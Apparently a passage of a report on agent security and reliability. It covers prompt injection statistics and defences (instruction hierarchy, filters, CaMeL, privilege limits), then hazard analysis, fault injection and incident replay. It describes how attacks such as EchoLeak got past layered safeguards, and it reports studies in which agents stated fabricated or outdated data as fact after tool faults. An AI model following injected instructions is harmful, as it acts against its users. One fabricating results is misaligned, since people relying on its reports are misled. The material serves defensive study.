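Tests are changing to keep up with the attacks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the competition is now held repeatedly, and its organisers have added a three-week public contest to attack agents as companies deploy them, including their scaffolding as well as their models.

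### Why a small success rate can be dangerous

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

In practice, repeated attempts at prompt injection are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which a strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and over 99% with 100.

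The likely reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a 2% chance of failure at each attempt and the other half can't fail at all. The average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only about 43% of tasks:

0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) ≈ 43%.

The programming test in the table shows the same pattern. If successful attacks on Opus 5 had been spread evenly, attackers with a 0.56% success rate and 200 attempts per scenario would have broken about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but they broke 13. A developer can look for what those 13 have in common. An average can also hide a task on which the model fails nearly every time.

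Attackers are still more likely to succeed if they keep trying. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, operated a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, and safeguards reduced it only to 57.1%.

An attacker can also reach many agents with one piece of text. If 10,000 agents read a hostile web page and each has a 0.2% chance of following its instructions, 20 will do so on average. But many of those agents may use the same model, which could cause them to fail together, so the number could be close to zero for one wording and in the thousands for another.

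### Training models to rank instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a language model to a computer that runs every program with full privileges. It proposes training models to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. For example, a shop's system prompt would rank above a customer's message, which would rank above a product description. Developers create examples of such conflicts and reward the model for following the higher-ranked instruction.

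The first version of the instruction hierarchy had three levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five, and treats a violation as more serious when it overrides a higher level. For example, a tool result that overrides the platform's safety rules should count for more in training than one that changes the tone of a reply.

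This training can teach a model to stop work whenever a document contains anything like an instruction. To prevent this, OpenAI rewarded the models that faced GPT-Red's attacks both for resisting them and for finishing their original tasks. One class of attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says that normal capabilities were unaffected, though it did that evaluation itself.

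Training a model on more attacks doesn't always make it safer. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with Qwen3-4B, a small model. One automated tool found 7,132 working attacks and another 4,282. The researchers trained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with new attacks on 40 tasks known to be vulnerable. At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 tasks and the other copy in 11. The researchers suspect that the larger collection mostly repeated a few tricks in different words. The test was small, but three of the four versions of the experiment gave the same result.

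The PIPETTE method rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. The agent also finished 64.95% of ordinary tasks, compared with 61.86% before training, so the added security did not make it less useful in this test. Attackers who rewrote their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 vulnerable tasks.

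### Filters on what goes in and out

A filter can check text before the model reads it, or check an action before the scaffolding carries it out. Anthropic's "auto mode" does both. In the browser test, it reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%. But when Opus 4.8 operated a computer, a filter on incoming text alone reduced the rate only from 7.14% to 5.11%.

No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on. Even if 2.3% of similar scenarios were vulnerable, testers would have about a 5% chance of finding none among 129.

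Anthropic argues that an attacker has to defeat the two layers independently. EchoLeak is a reason to doubt that layers fail independently, because its designers studied each of Copilot's protections and built one attack that got past them all.

How much a filter disrupts an agent's work depends on what it does with the text it flags. PromptGuard, a tool that detects injections, removes the whole email or document, including any facts the agent needed. According to Help Net Security, it blocked slightly more of one kind of attack than PIPETTE did, but the agent it protected finished only 16.19% of users' tasks while under that attack. An attacker may therefore be able to stop the agent from working even without being able to steal anything.

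False alarms also create work when nobody is attacking. Suppose the shop's agent reads 200 emails a day, one email in 100,000 is hostile, and the filter wrongly flags 0.5% of honest ones. The filter will flag about one honest email a day, and a hostile one will arrive about every 500 days. Staff who check the flagged emails will see roughly 500 false alarms for each attack, and may stop checking them.

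David C is especially wary of filters that search for known phrases, since an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. Marking outside text as data takes fewer resources and removes none of it. Microsoft does this with spotlighting, which makes injection harder but still depends on the model treating the marked text as data. Attackers who adapt to a particular defence have defeated many defences that looked almost perfect when published.

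### Giving the agent less power

Limited permissions reduce what an attacker gains from an injection, though they don't make it less likely to work. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The rule is that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should fall to that person's level. For example, a stranger can't issue refunds from a shop's account, so an agent that has just read a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

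The support agent's scaffolding could restrict every lookup to the orders of the customer who has logged in, so a hostile message could reveal only that customer's records. The shop could also let the agent refund up to £50 on its own and require staff approval for anything larger. If an attacker makes 100 attempts and two succeed, the shop loses at most £100. However, staff also have to approve legitimate refunds above £50.

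Reddy and Gujral suggest that an assistant like Copilot should use internal documents by default and include outside emails only when the user asks. This would have stopped EchoLeak in most cases, but the assistant would miss a supplier's email that contained the answer. Their ratings of this and seven other defences are based on reasoning rather than experiments.

OpenAI similarly advises users of its Atlas browser to keep the agent logged out of websites it doesn't need for the task, and to give it a narrow job instead of asking it to read their email and do whatever is necessary. The agent also asks for confirmation before sending an email or buying something. That could have stopped the resignation letter if the user had read the request before approving it.

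### Separating commands from data

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, doesn't rely on a model to recognise hostile text. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how CaMeL works. Suppose the shop's manager asks an agent to find the delivery date in today's email from the boot supplier and send that date to the warehouse.

1. A planning model sees only the manager's request. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the date and sends the date to the warehouse.
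2. Ordinary software runs the program. It gives the email to a second model, which can extract information but can't give instructions to the planner.
3. The software stores the date with a label that records where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

A hostile instruction in the email can't add a step, because the planner has already written the program and never reads the email. It could still corrupt a value. For example, if the plan included a reply to an address given in the email, an attacker could supply his own. The label would show that the address came from outside, so the policy could refuse to send the customer list there. But if the supplier's email gives the wrong date, the warehouse will receive it.

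Protection against added steps no longer depends on how cleverly the attacker writes. But nobody can plan some tasks before reading the text. If the manager says "do whatever the supplier needs", the planner can't write the program, because the steps depend on what the email asks for. Someone also has to write the policies, and a strict policy will refuse some legitimate calls.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out a weakness in the programs. They use a restricted form of Python, and Python's flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance where information will go. The paper recommends CaMeL for companies that can't retrain their models, such as the shop, which uses a hosted model. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft has developed a system called FIDES that also controls the flow of information and is meant to block indirect injection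 with fixed rules.

### Can anyone remove the problem?

David C argues that prompt injection may never go away the way SQL injection largely has. Ranking, marking and filtering are all attempts to separate instructions from data in a technology that doesn't distinguish them internally. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning an assistant that an outsider can always trick into misusing its powers. In the same month, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

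The test results are consistent with this. Attack success rates have fallen a long way, and 0.2% may be low enough for many uses. But the attackers in these tests still sometimes succeeded against every model when it had no extra safeguards, and a low measured rate applies only to the attacks that testers tried.

Supporters of protection by design can accept all this, because their argument is about the whole system. A bank can tolerate a clerk who is sometimes fooled if the clerk can't transfer money without a second signature. The shop can likewise tolerate a model that is sometimes misled by a hostile email if the code around the model limits what happens next. David C largely agrees. He recommends safeguards that don't depend on a language model, and cites CaMeL as one of the first major publications on the subject.

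How much useful work such designs allow remains in dispute. They suit the warehouse example because the email supplies only a fact, but they are much less suited to an assistant that manages a whole inbox, since its purpose is to let other people's emails affect what it does. If the designer forbids this, the assistant is of little use, but if the designer allows it, a persuasive email can still cause a bad action that the policy permits.

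David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool for systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk. He also warns that companies could repeat the history of SQL injection. People described the attack in the 1990s, but it peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on SQL. It took about a decade of break-ins and leaks before safer defaults made such attacks rare.

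## How are failure paths found before an accident and traced after one?

Engineers can look for failure paths on paper before an accident. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the parts of a system and examines how each could fail. A fault tree traces one unwanted event back to its causes. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the losses people want to avoid and identifies actions that could lead to them. Engineers can then break a part on purpose to see whether the system behaves as they predicted. After an accident, investigators can replay the events with one part changed if they have good enough records.

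### Starting from each part

A team doing an FMEA lists the system's parts and the ways each one can fail. For each failure, it writes down the likely cause, the effect on users and how anyone would notice. It then decides which failures to deal with first, often by scoring each one from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection and multiplying the scores. The table shows this analysis for the shop's support agent, with invented scores.

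| Part | How it fails | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order service | Returns an error code | The agent says it can't see her orders | 3 | 7 | 1 | 21 |
| Order service | Returns an empty list with no error | The agent says she has no orders | 6 | 4 | 8 | 192 |
| Hosted model | Puts the wrong order number in a tool call | She hears about someone else's parcel | 8 | 2 | 6 | 96 |
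| Payment company | Loses the confirmation of a refund | The agent refunds her twice | 5 | 3 | 4 | 60 |

The empty list gets the highest product mainly because it looks like the record of a new customer, which makes it hard to detect.

The products can mislead because the scores are rankings, not measurements. A leak of the whole customer list might score 10 for severity, 1 for frequency and 2 for detection, giving a product of 20, which is lower than the 21 for an outage that only annoys people. A sensible team looks at the most severe failures first, whatever their products.

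FMEA normally considers one failure at a time, so it can miss harm that occurs only when two failures combine. It can also miss harm that occurs when no part fails. For example, when the order service and the agent use "shipped" in different senses, both do what their developers intended, so neither would have an obvious row in the table.

### Working back from a wrong answer

To build a fault tree, a team chooses one unwanted event and asks what could directly cause it. The team joins the causes with an OR gate if any one of them would be enough, or with an AND gate if the event needs all of them. It then asks the same question about each cause until it reaches causes it can measure or fix.

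Here is a small tree for "the agent gives a customer a wrong answer about her order". Any one of these is enough:

- The order service sends an outdated record, and the agent repeats it.
- The model misreads a correct record.
- All three of these happen together:
  - The lookup doesn't return her orders.
  - Nothing tells the model that they are missing.
  - The model answers as if it had them.

The next step is to find the smallest combinations of causes that produce the event, called minimal cut sets. This tree has three. A misread record can cause a wrong answer without any other failure, so the shop has nothing in place to stop it. Missing orders cause a wrong answer only if two other things also go wrong, so the shop can prevent it by blocking any one of those three failures.

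A fault tree contains only the paths to its top event, so this one would never reveal a double refund. A basic tree also doesn't show the order in which events occur. Its calculations can be badly wrong if two causes it treats as independent share a cause, such as a network fault that loses both the orders and the error message.

### Ten wrong answers a day

The tree's AND gate can give an estimate of how often customers get wrong answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent handles 10,000 requests a day, each of which needs an order lookup. The agent loses the lookup in 2% of requests, or 200. In 10% of those, or 20, nothing signals the loss. The model answers half of the 20 wrongly:

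10,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 10 wrong answers.

Now suppose the shop improves its scaffolding so that it signals 99% of the losses instead of 90%. Only two losses a day are now unsignalled:

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 1 wrong answer.

The order service is no more reliable than before, and the model is no better at detecting missing data. To get the same result without changing its own code, the shop would need either to have its supplier cut lost lookups from 2% to 0.2%, or to use a model that gave wrong answers after 5% of lost lookups instead of 50%.

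Each percentage has to apply to the cases left by the step before, so the 10% is the share of lost lookups that are unsignalled, not of all requests. The daily average also doesn't show how the losses are spread over the day. If requests arrive evenly, one outage of about 29 minutes would account for all 200 losses. The shop would notice a sudden jump in empty order lists much more easily than 20 scattered through the day.

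The calculation also assumes that the agent never gives a wrong answer after a signalled loss. This assumption matters a great deal, and the shop can't check it on paper.

### Starting from what people could lose

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed STPA. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) summarises the method's four steps, which would apply to the support agent as follows.

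1. The team names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. One loss is money that the shop didn't owe, and one hazard is a refund for goods it hasn't got back.
2. It draws who or what controls what, and the feedback each controller receives. The shop's staff set the refund rules, the agent sends refund commands to the payment company, and the warehouse reports which parcels have arrived.
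3. It asks how each command could be unsafe.
4. It works out why a controller might give the unsafe command.

In the third step, analysts check each command for four kinds of problem.

| Problem | Example with a refund |
|---|---|
| The command is missing | The agent doesn't refund a customer whose boots have arrived |
| The command is wrong in the circumstances | It refunds boots that she still has |
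| The timing or order is wrong | It refunds her before the warehouse has opened the parcel |
| The command stops too soon or goes on too long | It refunds one of two pairs and stops |

The last kind applies more naturally to continuous commands, such as a car's braking.

Suppose the team asks why the agent might refund a customer before anyone has opened her parcel. It may find that the warehouse marks a parcel as "received" when the courier hands it over, while in the agent's instructions "received" means that someone has checked the contents. An FMEA tends to miss this sort of path, in which no part has broken. The shop could add an "inspected" status and have the refund tool reject any order without it.

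STPA treats people as controllers too. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists what analysts usually check for a human operator, including missing, late or unclear information and a mistaken idea of how the system behaves. For the Waymo worker in Michigan who answered "No" about the school bus, an analyst would want to know what the worker could see and how old the picture was, which a label of "human error" would leave out.

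STPA gives no probabilities, so it couldn't have produced the estimate of ten wrong answers a day. It also depends on the team's diagram, so a team that leaves out the courier won't ask what the courier's messages mean. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, note that developers of machine-learning products rarely adopt FMEA or STPA, and that two obstacles are the time and the experienced safety engineers these methods require. They suggest having language models do part of the analysis, with people checking the critical steps.

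### What has STPA found in AI systems?

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies an adapted version of STPA to an imaginary calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. In the example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. With every tool working and no attacker involved, the agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to her colleagues.

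Doshi and colleagues start their analysis with the people affected and what each of them values. The user values privacy, so one possible loss is a leak of private information. Her colleagues value timely news, so another is a late notice. From these losses they derive requirements, and then rules precise enough for software to enforce. One rule keeps the details of an event from anyone who isn't attending it. Another requires the agent to follow every change to an event with one email to each attendee. Software outside the agent would check each tool call, so the agent couldn't ignore the rules.

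They then built a mathematical model of the agent and its tools in a language called Alloy, whose software searches every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The search quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were left out, but found none when they were included. With the rules in place, the agent could still reschedule a meeting and tell people about it.

This is good evidence that the rules work as intended within the model, but they weren't tested on a working agent, and the result relies on someone having correctly labelled the appointment as private. The study also didn't compare STPA with another method, so it can't show that STPA found the problem sooner or more reliably than an experienced developer would have.

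*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to analyse hazards. The hazards it lists include an unlogged call to the model, and two outputs that come from different versions of the model without anyone knowing. Either would make a later investigation harder. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to a published scenario about controlling advanced AI and found that it can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss.

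### Do failure rates make sense for software?

Khlaaf objects to using FMEA and fault trees on AI systems because engineers developed them for parts that fail at random. For example, nobody can predict which chip radiation will disable next, but engineers can measure how often chips of that kind fail and plan for it. Software failures are systematic, meaning that something in the design causes them whenever the right conditions occur, until someone changes the design.

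The scaffolding that reads only a customer's ten oldest orders, for example, fails every time a customer asks about an order it left out, and never for customers with ten orders or fewer. The share of customers with more than ten orders depends on how often they order, not on the code, so it might rise from, say, 3% to 5% after a Christmas sale even though nothing in the software has worn out.

The same goes for the 10% of lost lookups that go unreported. They probably aren't a random tenth. One piece of code may turn a particular kind of error into an empty list every time. In that case, finding and correcting that code would be better than adding a general safeguard that catches most of the losses.

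Khlaaf also objects to the scope of FMEA, which deals with defects in components. She argues that it belongs inside a broader assessment that covers the behaviour of the whole system, and she recommends building on system-level frameworks such as MIL-STD-882E, a US military safety standard.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) proposes a way to adapt FMEA to AI that sorts failures into four levels. A technical component can fail, as when a model makes a wrong prediction. The agent's working loop can fail, for example by retrying without limit. The agent can break a rule, for example by acting without permission. The arrangement of several agents, or of the people overseeing them, can let errors spread.

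Pan and colleagues' "AI-FMEA" is a table of 12 failure modes that lists the level, typical causes, warning signs and controls for each. For tool failures, these include timeouts and changed interfaces as causes, a jump in tool errors as a warning sign, and circuit breakers as a control. The table has no frequency scores, so users don't have to treat a bug as a random event. It also covers failures between components. In one case they describe, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a model presents it as current and a technician follows it, although no single component appears to have failed.

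This answers part of Khlaaf's objection, because a team can use FMEA as an organised list of things to check without trusting its failure rates. But the team still has to think of an interaction before listing it, and a table of failure modes helps less with that than a diagram of who controls what.

The paper proposes AI-FMEA but doesn't test it. Its three case studies are about statistical models. The first covers 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when test cars from four companies left autonomous mode on Californian roads. The rate per mile was falling for Cruise and Pony AI, but the trends for Waymo and Zoox were not clear. The second concerns an image classifier under attack, and the third simulated errors spreading between a car's perception modules. No team uses the AI-FMEA table to look for failures in any of them. A proper test would give two teams the same agent,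 have only one of them use AI-FMEA, and compare the failures each team listed with those that later occurred.

### Breaking a tool on purpose

Fault injection means introducing a fault deliberately and watching what happens. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces chaos engineering, one version of this practice, to Netflix, which disrupted its own running services to check that they would keep working. The shop could test a copy of its agent by making the order service return an empty list 1,000 times, which would replace the invented 50% in the calculation with a measured figure.

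Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, did something similar with four agents, built on two Llama models, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They wrote 30 tasks that used real files, databases and a small web server, and they deliberately caused nine kinds of fault. Each task had a known answer and another way to reach it. In 2,100 runs with a planned fault, agents got the right answer 45.6% of the time. They admitted failure or gave no result in 37.1%, and stated something wrong or unsupported as fact in 17.3%. One agent read half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750.

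They then kept the fault in the same place and changed only what the tool returned.

| What the tool returned | Correct | Wrong or unsupported answer | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data is unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Partial data did the most damage. A clear message helped, but agents still gave a wrong or unsupported answer in 16% of the runs that had one, which undermines the assumption that signalled losses are harmless. At these rates, the shop's 20 unsignalled losses a day would produce about four wrong answers, and its 180 signalled losses about 29. Signalling 99% of losses would reduce the total only from about 33 to 32.

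The shop's real figures would probably differ, because these tasks needed several steps, none of the agents used the strongest models of 2026, and a question about one parcel leaves a model less to make up. The shop should measure what its agent does after an error message before it spends money on producing more error messages. Having the scaffolding, rather than the model, tell the customer that her orders are unavailable might work better.

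Kaynar and colleagues also tried instructing the agent never to invent data, which reduced wrong or unsupported answers from 17.3% to 13.7% overall. The instruction didn't help when the tool returned partial data, because the agent had no sign that anything was missing. Having a second model supervise the agent, with the help of checks in ordinary code, reduced the rate to 10.8%. This was also weak on partial data, since the supervisor normally stepped in only after an error. For the shop, a simple count could help more. If the order service reports that a customer has 14 orders and the scaffolding has received ten, code can detect the gap without a model.

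In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured whether agents notice faults. Six models attempted 24 tasks in 1,920 trials, each with either no fault or one of four faults. When a tool returned an explicit error, agents treated it as a problem 91.3% of the time. When it returned a plausible wrong value, they did so 58.8% of the time. The second figure overstates how well agents detect wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked properly.

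Models that reason at length before acting noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts, although they were more likely to change their next action. An instruction to check every result had no clear effect on the two Claude models that received it. A language model judged whether the agent had noticed a fault from what the agent wrote, so an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it would count as having missed it. The judge agreed with a human on about 86% of a sample.

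Both studies used simulated work and faults chosen by the researchers, so they can show what an agent does after a fault but not how often faults occur. The shop would have to get the 2% figure for lost lookups from its own records.

### What an investigator needs to know

Suppose a customer complains that the agent told her that her boots had not shipped, when they had. The log shows that the order service returned an error code. Ezell and colleagues would call the agent's part in this a cognitive error, alongside any factors in the system or its context. They divide cognitive errors into four kinds, which could each explain the complaint:

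- Observation: the agent overlooked the error code.
- Understanding: it took the code to mean "not shipped yet".
- Decision-making: it recognised the error but guessed instead of saying that it couldn't check.
- Action execution: it decided to try again but put the wrong order number in the second request.

Ezell and colleagues use the categories to describe flaws that people can see in an agent's outputs and behaviour, and to suggest where to look next. They don't claim that a model thinks as a person does. They also regard these errors as the last in a chain of causes, so an investigation shouldn't stop at "it misunderstood the code". The shop's developers, for example, might have passed the model a bare number that even a person would struggle to interpret.

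An agent's written reasoning can help separate the four. If it contains "the order has not shipped", the agent probably misunderstood the code. But such text doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, so it is only a clue.

Ezell and colleagues ask companies to keep three kinds of record.

| Record | What it includes | What it could settle about the boots |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, outside information, the model's reasoning and replies, and the inputs and outputs of each part of the scaffolding, with times | Whether the error code reached the model |
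| System documentation | The exact model and version, settings such as randomness, and a log of changes | Whether a recent update changed how the agent handles errors |
| Tool information | The tool's version, instructions, errors, and its state before, during and after use | What the order service actually held at that moment |

They distinguish what a company reports from what it keeps in case an investigator asks for it. A report on the boots could leave out the customer's name and address, while the shop kept the full log securely. If the scaffolding recorded only the final reply, nobody could tell whether an error code had been lost or misread.

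Storing logs costs money and can put people's privacy at risk. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers have nothing stored. If a customer notices a missing refund after six weeks, the model provider may therefore have already deleted its copy. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases. The shop could keep its refund logs for a year and delete logs of ordinary questions after a month.

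Pan and colleagues also want companies to log how much work the system did, since nobody can calculate a failure rate without it.

### Replaying an incident with one change

A log can show that one event happened before another, but not that it was the cause. An investigator can test this by rerunning the incident with only the suspected cause changed. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports this kind of experiment, which puts one wrong but correctly formatted value into a tool call and compares the run with a clean run of the same task.

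In the case of the customer with 14 orders whose new boots the agent couldn't find, the log shows that the model received only her ten oldest orders. The investigator sends the model the same system prompt, message and ten orders, with the same settings, to check that the wrong answer comes back, and then repeats the test with all 14 orders. If the agent now finds the boots, the missing orders were a cause of the failure. If it still can't find them, the investigator has to look for other causes.

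*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a testing tool that runs an agent normally and stores every response from the agent's tools. It then runs the agent again on the stored responses, but changes one of them. If the change causes a failure, the developer can add a fix and repeat the test with the same fault.

In one test, five agents attempted 120 scenarios. The best passed 105 and the weakest 77. When a tool timed out, the weakest agent passed three scenarios out of ten, and adding automatic retries raised that to ten. None of the fixes tested helped much with outdated data. In one scenario, a tool gave India's population from the 2011 census when the task asked for the latest figure, and three of the five agents presented it as current. The test's developers wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves, so they caution that these findings are only a hypothesis about agents in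 general.

Random outputs make a single replay weak evidence. Suppose the agent gives a wrong answer half the time whether it sees ten orders or 14. An investigator who runs each version once will see a wrong answer with ten and a right answer with 14 in

0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

of such investigations, and may blame the missing orders when they made no difference. If she runs each version 20 times and gets 12 wrong answers with ten orders and one with 14, chance is a very unlikely explanation. A rare failure needs many more runs.

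Kraishan's results show that comparing a run that had a fault with a normal run can easily mislead, because normal runs also differ from each other. Two normal runs of the same task reached the same final state only 63.3% of the time. Runs with a timeout matched a normal run 59.6% of the time, so the timeouts may have made little difference. Only removing a tool had a clear effect, with 39.9% matching. Mazumder and Lia found much less variation when they repeated 36 of their scenarios, all of which gave the same result both times. However, they were checking whether the agent passed or failed, which can stay the same even when its actions differ.

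An investigator can reduce the randomness by setting the model to always choose the most likely next token. But the customer's agent didn't use that setting, so the test may not reproduce the reply she received. Small differences in how the servers do arithmetic can also change the result. One of the 2025 bugs in Claude's servers appeared or disappeared depending on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

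A replayed agent may also make requests that it didn't make in the original run. Given all 14 orders, it might request the courier's tracking page, for which the log has no response. Mazumder and Lia's tool sends such new requests to the real service. But the tracking page may have changed since an old incident, and a refund request could pay out real money. The investigator would need test copies of these services, with the records as they stood at the time of the incident.

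Even a clear result identifies only one of the conditions the failure depended on. The wrong answer about the boots might also disappear if the scaffolding marked the list as incomplete, or if the model responded "I can see only ten orders". Each replay would be correct, but the shop would still have to decide which part to repair.

Hosted models are the hardest part to replay because the provider may have updated or withdrawn the version involved in the incident. If a replay doesn't reproduce the error, the investigator can't tell whether she has misunderstood the incident or the provider has changed the model. Ezell and colleagues want providers to give investigators secure access to the same version, running in the same conditions, but only for sufficiently serious incidents.

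The shop can still replay its own scaffolding, which doesn't vary at random as the model does. If it has kept the old code and the order service's response, it can run the code on that response and see whether the last four orders are dropped. This test doesn't use the model, so the shop can run it even years after the provider has retired the model.
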